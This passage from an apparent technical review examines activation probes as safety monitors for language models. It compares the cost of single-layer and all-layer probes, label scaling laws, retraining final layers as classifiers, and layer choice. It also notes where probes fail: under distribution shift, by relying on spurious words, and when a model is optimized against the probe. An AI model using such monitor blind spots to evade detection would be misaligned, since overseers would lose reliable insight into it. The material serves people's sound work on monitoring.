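$$2\times46\times4096\approx377{,}000$$

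Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of width 5,376, according to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). At that size, a probe needs about 11,000 operations per token to read one layer and about 667,000 to read all of them. A separate classifier as small as Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 12,000 times as many as the all-layer probe. Reading every layer adds about 0.001% to the compute needed to run the 27-billion-parameter model.

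Once deployed, a monitor that reads every layer needn't use much memory either. Its score is a sum over layers, so it can add each layer's contribution as the model computes it and then discard the activation. Training can take much more memory if the designer stores activations in advance. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of those dimensions take about 11 gigabytes for a million-token prompt, and those from all 62 layers take about 667. Training an all-layer probe this way would therefore greatly worsen the memory problem that Kramár and colleagues encountered.

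Operation counts also leave out overheads such as moving data. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, measured the delay directly on Llama-3.2-3B, with probes that read every token at every layer. The model alone took 26 milliseconds per prompt. Adding their simplest probe raised this to 30 milliseconds, and their most elaborate one raised it to 40. Running a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters first raised it to 123. Reading all layers therefore added much less delay than running a separate model, but even the simplest probe added about 12% to the time, far more than its operation count would suggest.

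### How many labels each design needs

A linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 3,584 weights to learn if it reads one layer and 100,352 if it reads all 28. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how much training data the larger probe needs by comparing Anthropic's all-layer design with a probe that reads only the last token at one layer, using between 32 and a million labels.

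One of the six tasks was to recognize false statements. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the answer, such as the military branch a person served in. The false answer was always true of someone else, which made it harder for a probe to succeed by spotting unusual words.

They define a probe's error as one minus its AUROC. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 models, the error with plentiful labels fell with the model's size $N$, in billions of parameters, roughly as

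$$E(N)=0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

With only $D$ labels, the error is higher:

$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{3400}{3400+D\sqrt N}$$

For a model with 32 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.23 with 1,000 labels, 0.09 with 10,000 and 0.07 with a million. The single-layer probe follows a similar law but gets close to its own limit with fewer labels.

On Qwen2.5-32B, the single-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe was better with more. Wu and Wei had predicted from smaller models that the crossover would come at 9,300 labels. They had also predicted that even with a million labels the all-layer probe would have only a modest advantage, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.077 for the single-layer probe.

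The crossing point does not hold generally. Wu and Wei sampled 200 combinations of model and label count across the six tasks. Switching designs at 10,000 labels gave the better probe, or one almost as good, in 68% of them. Fitting the laws to smaller models first raised this to 82%, compared with 61% for always reading all layers.

The comparison also does not isolate depth, because the all-layer probe scores every token and keeps the highest smoothed score, while the other reads only the last token. A last-token probe suits short factual statements, since the model has read the whole claim by then, but it may not suit other tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes were consistently poor at recognizing high-stakes conversations, where the evidence may be spread over many tokens. To measure the effect of depth alone, a researcher would have to give both probes the same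 tokens and training method.

### Retraining only the final layer

Developers can also build a monitor by reusing most of the model and retraining a copy of its last few layers as a classifier, which leaves the original model unchanged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained the copied layers on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Their main measure was a version of AUROC that concentrates on false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

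Retraining only the final layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier that cost 25% as much to run as the main model. The researchers estimated the retrained layer's cost at about 4% of the main model's, but this figure is illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

This result suggests that late layers don't erase much of the signal. A classifier that retrains the last 16 layers starts from an earlier activation than one that retrains only the last layer, so it should have performed better if the layers in between had discarded much of the evidence of harm. Early experiments by Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the signal survives, since the quality of linear probes stayed high "right up until the final layer".

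However, their method made the late layers more likely to keep the signal. After each prompt, they appended a question about whether the conversation contained dangerous biological information, and trained the copied layers to complete the answer. The question made harmfulness relevant to the model's next word, so even the unchanged layers could collect information about it. When a monitor reads late activations during an ordinary reply, there is no such question.

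In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that first asking a version of GPT-4o about the property a probe is meant to detect made last-token probes more accurate, especially when labels were scarce. The question requires extra computation, but it lets a designer make a signal more readable without moving the probe to a different layer.

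### Choosing layers by testing or training

Tillman and Mossing also compared several evenly spaced layers for detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment. A layer about 75% of the way through the model worked roughly best, with or without the added question. McKenzie and colleagues chose a much earlier layer, 31 of 80, for their high-stakes probe on Llama-3.3-70B. In their comparison, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell only slowly. Neither study supports using the last layer by default, and their different choices give no reason to prefer the exact middle either. The best layer varied similarly in the sweeps for hallucination and deception.

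Meyoyan and Del Corro let the training process choose. Their probes first combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, $v^{(\ell)}$, and then combine the layers:

$$v=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,v^{(\ell)},\qquad \sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\alpha_\ell=1$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ depend on the prompt, so the probe can give more weight to different layers for different inputs. The table compares this method with simple pooling (taking the average or the maximum), a more flexible form of attention, and an older method that uses the model's first output logits. All four use Llama-3.2-3B and were tested on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The F1 score, out of 100, balances missed harms against false alarms.

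| What the monitor reads | Added parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 130,000 | 83.8 |
| All layers, simple pooling | 3,000 | 82.8 |
| All layers, learned weights | 100,000 | 86.0 |
| All layers, attention mechanism | 35 million | 88.6 |

Simple pooling did slightly worse than the logits, so access to the hidden layers helped only once the probe had a good way to combine them. The better results reflect the benefits of choosing tokens, choosing layers and adding parameters all at once, so they don't measure what any one layer contributes.

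On toxic prompts from another dataset, ToxicChat, the learned weights were spread over layers 17 to 28 of the 28-layer model. On harmless prompts, they concentrated on the last two layers, with a smaller share on the input embeddings. This suggests the later layers stay useful, but a weight is only a rough guide to a layer's influence. If one layer's vector is ten times longer than another's, the same weight gives it ten times the effect on the sum.

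### Labelled harms and unknown anomalies

All these probes are trained on examples of the harms they should catch, so their results do not show which layer is best for detecting something new. A misuse probe can work very well on a late layer where a distance score fitted only to normal data fails.

Probes detect even known kinds of harm less well on data that differ from their training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro's best probe on Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 84.5 on ToxicChat when trained on that dataset, but only 72.9 when trained on WildGuardMix. They warn that such probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors until they removed the word "emergency". Reading more layers might not correct this kind of mistake, because the probe may have learned from its training examples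 to rely on the word. Optimizing a model against a probe can also weaken the signal the probe reads.

None of these studies measured compression. The advantage of reading all layers in Claude could come from a loss of detail in the late layers, but errors cancelling out across layers would explain it equally well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure compression and detection at each layer of the same model, and check whether a stronger probe could recover from the late layer what a linear probe missed.
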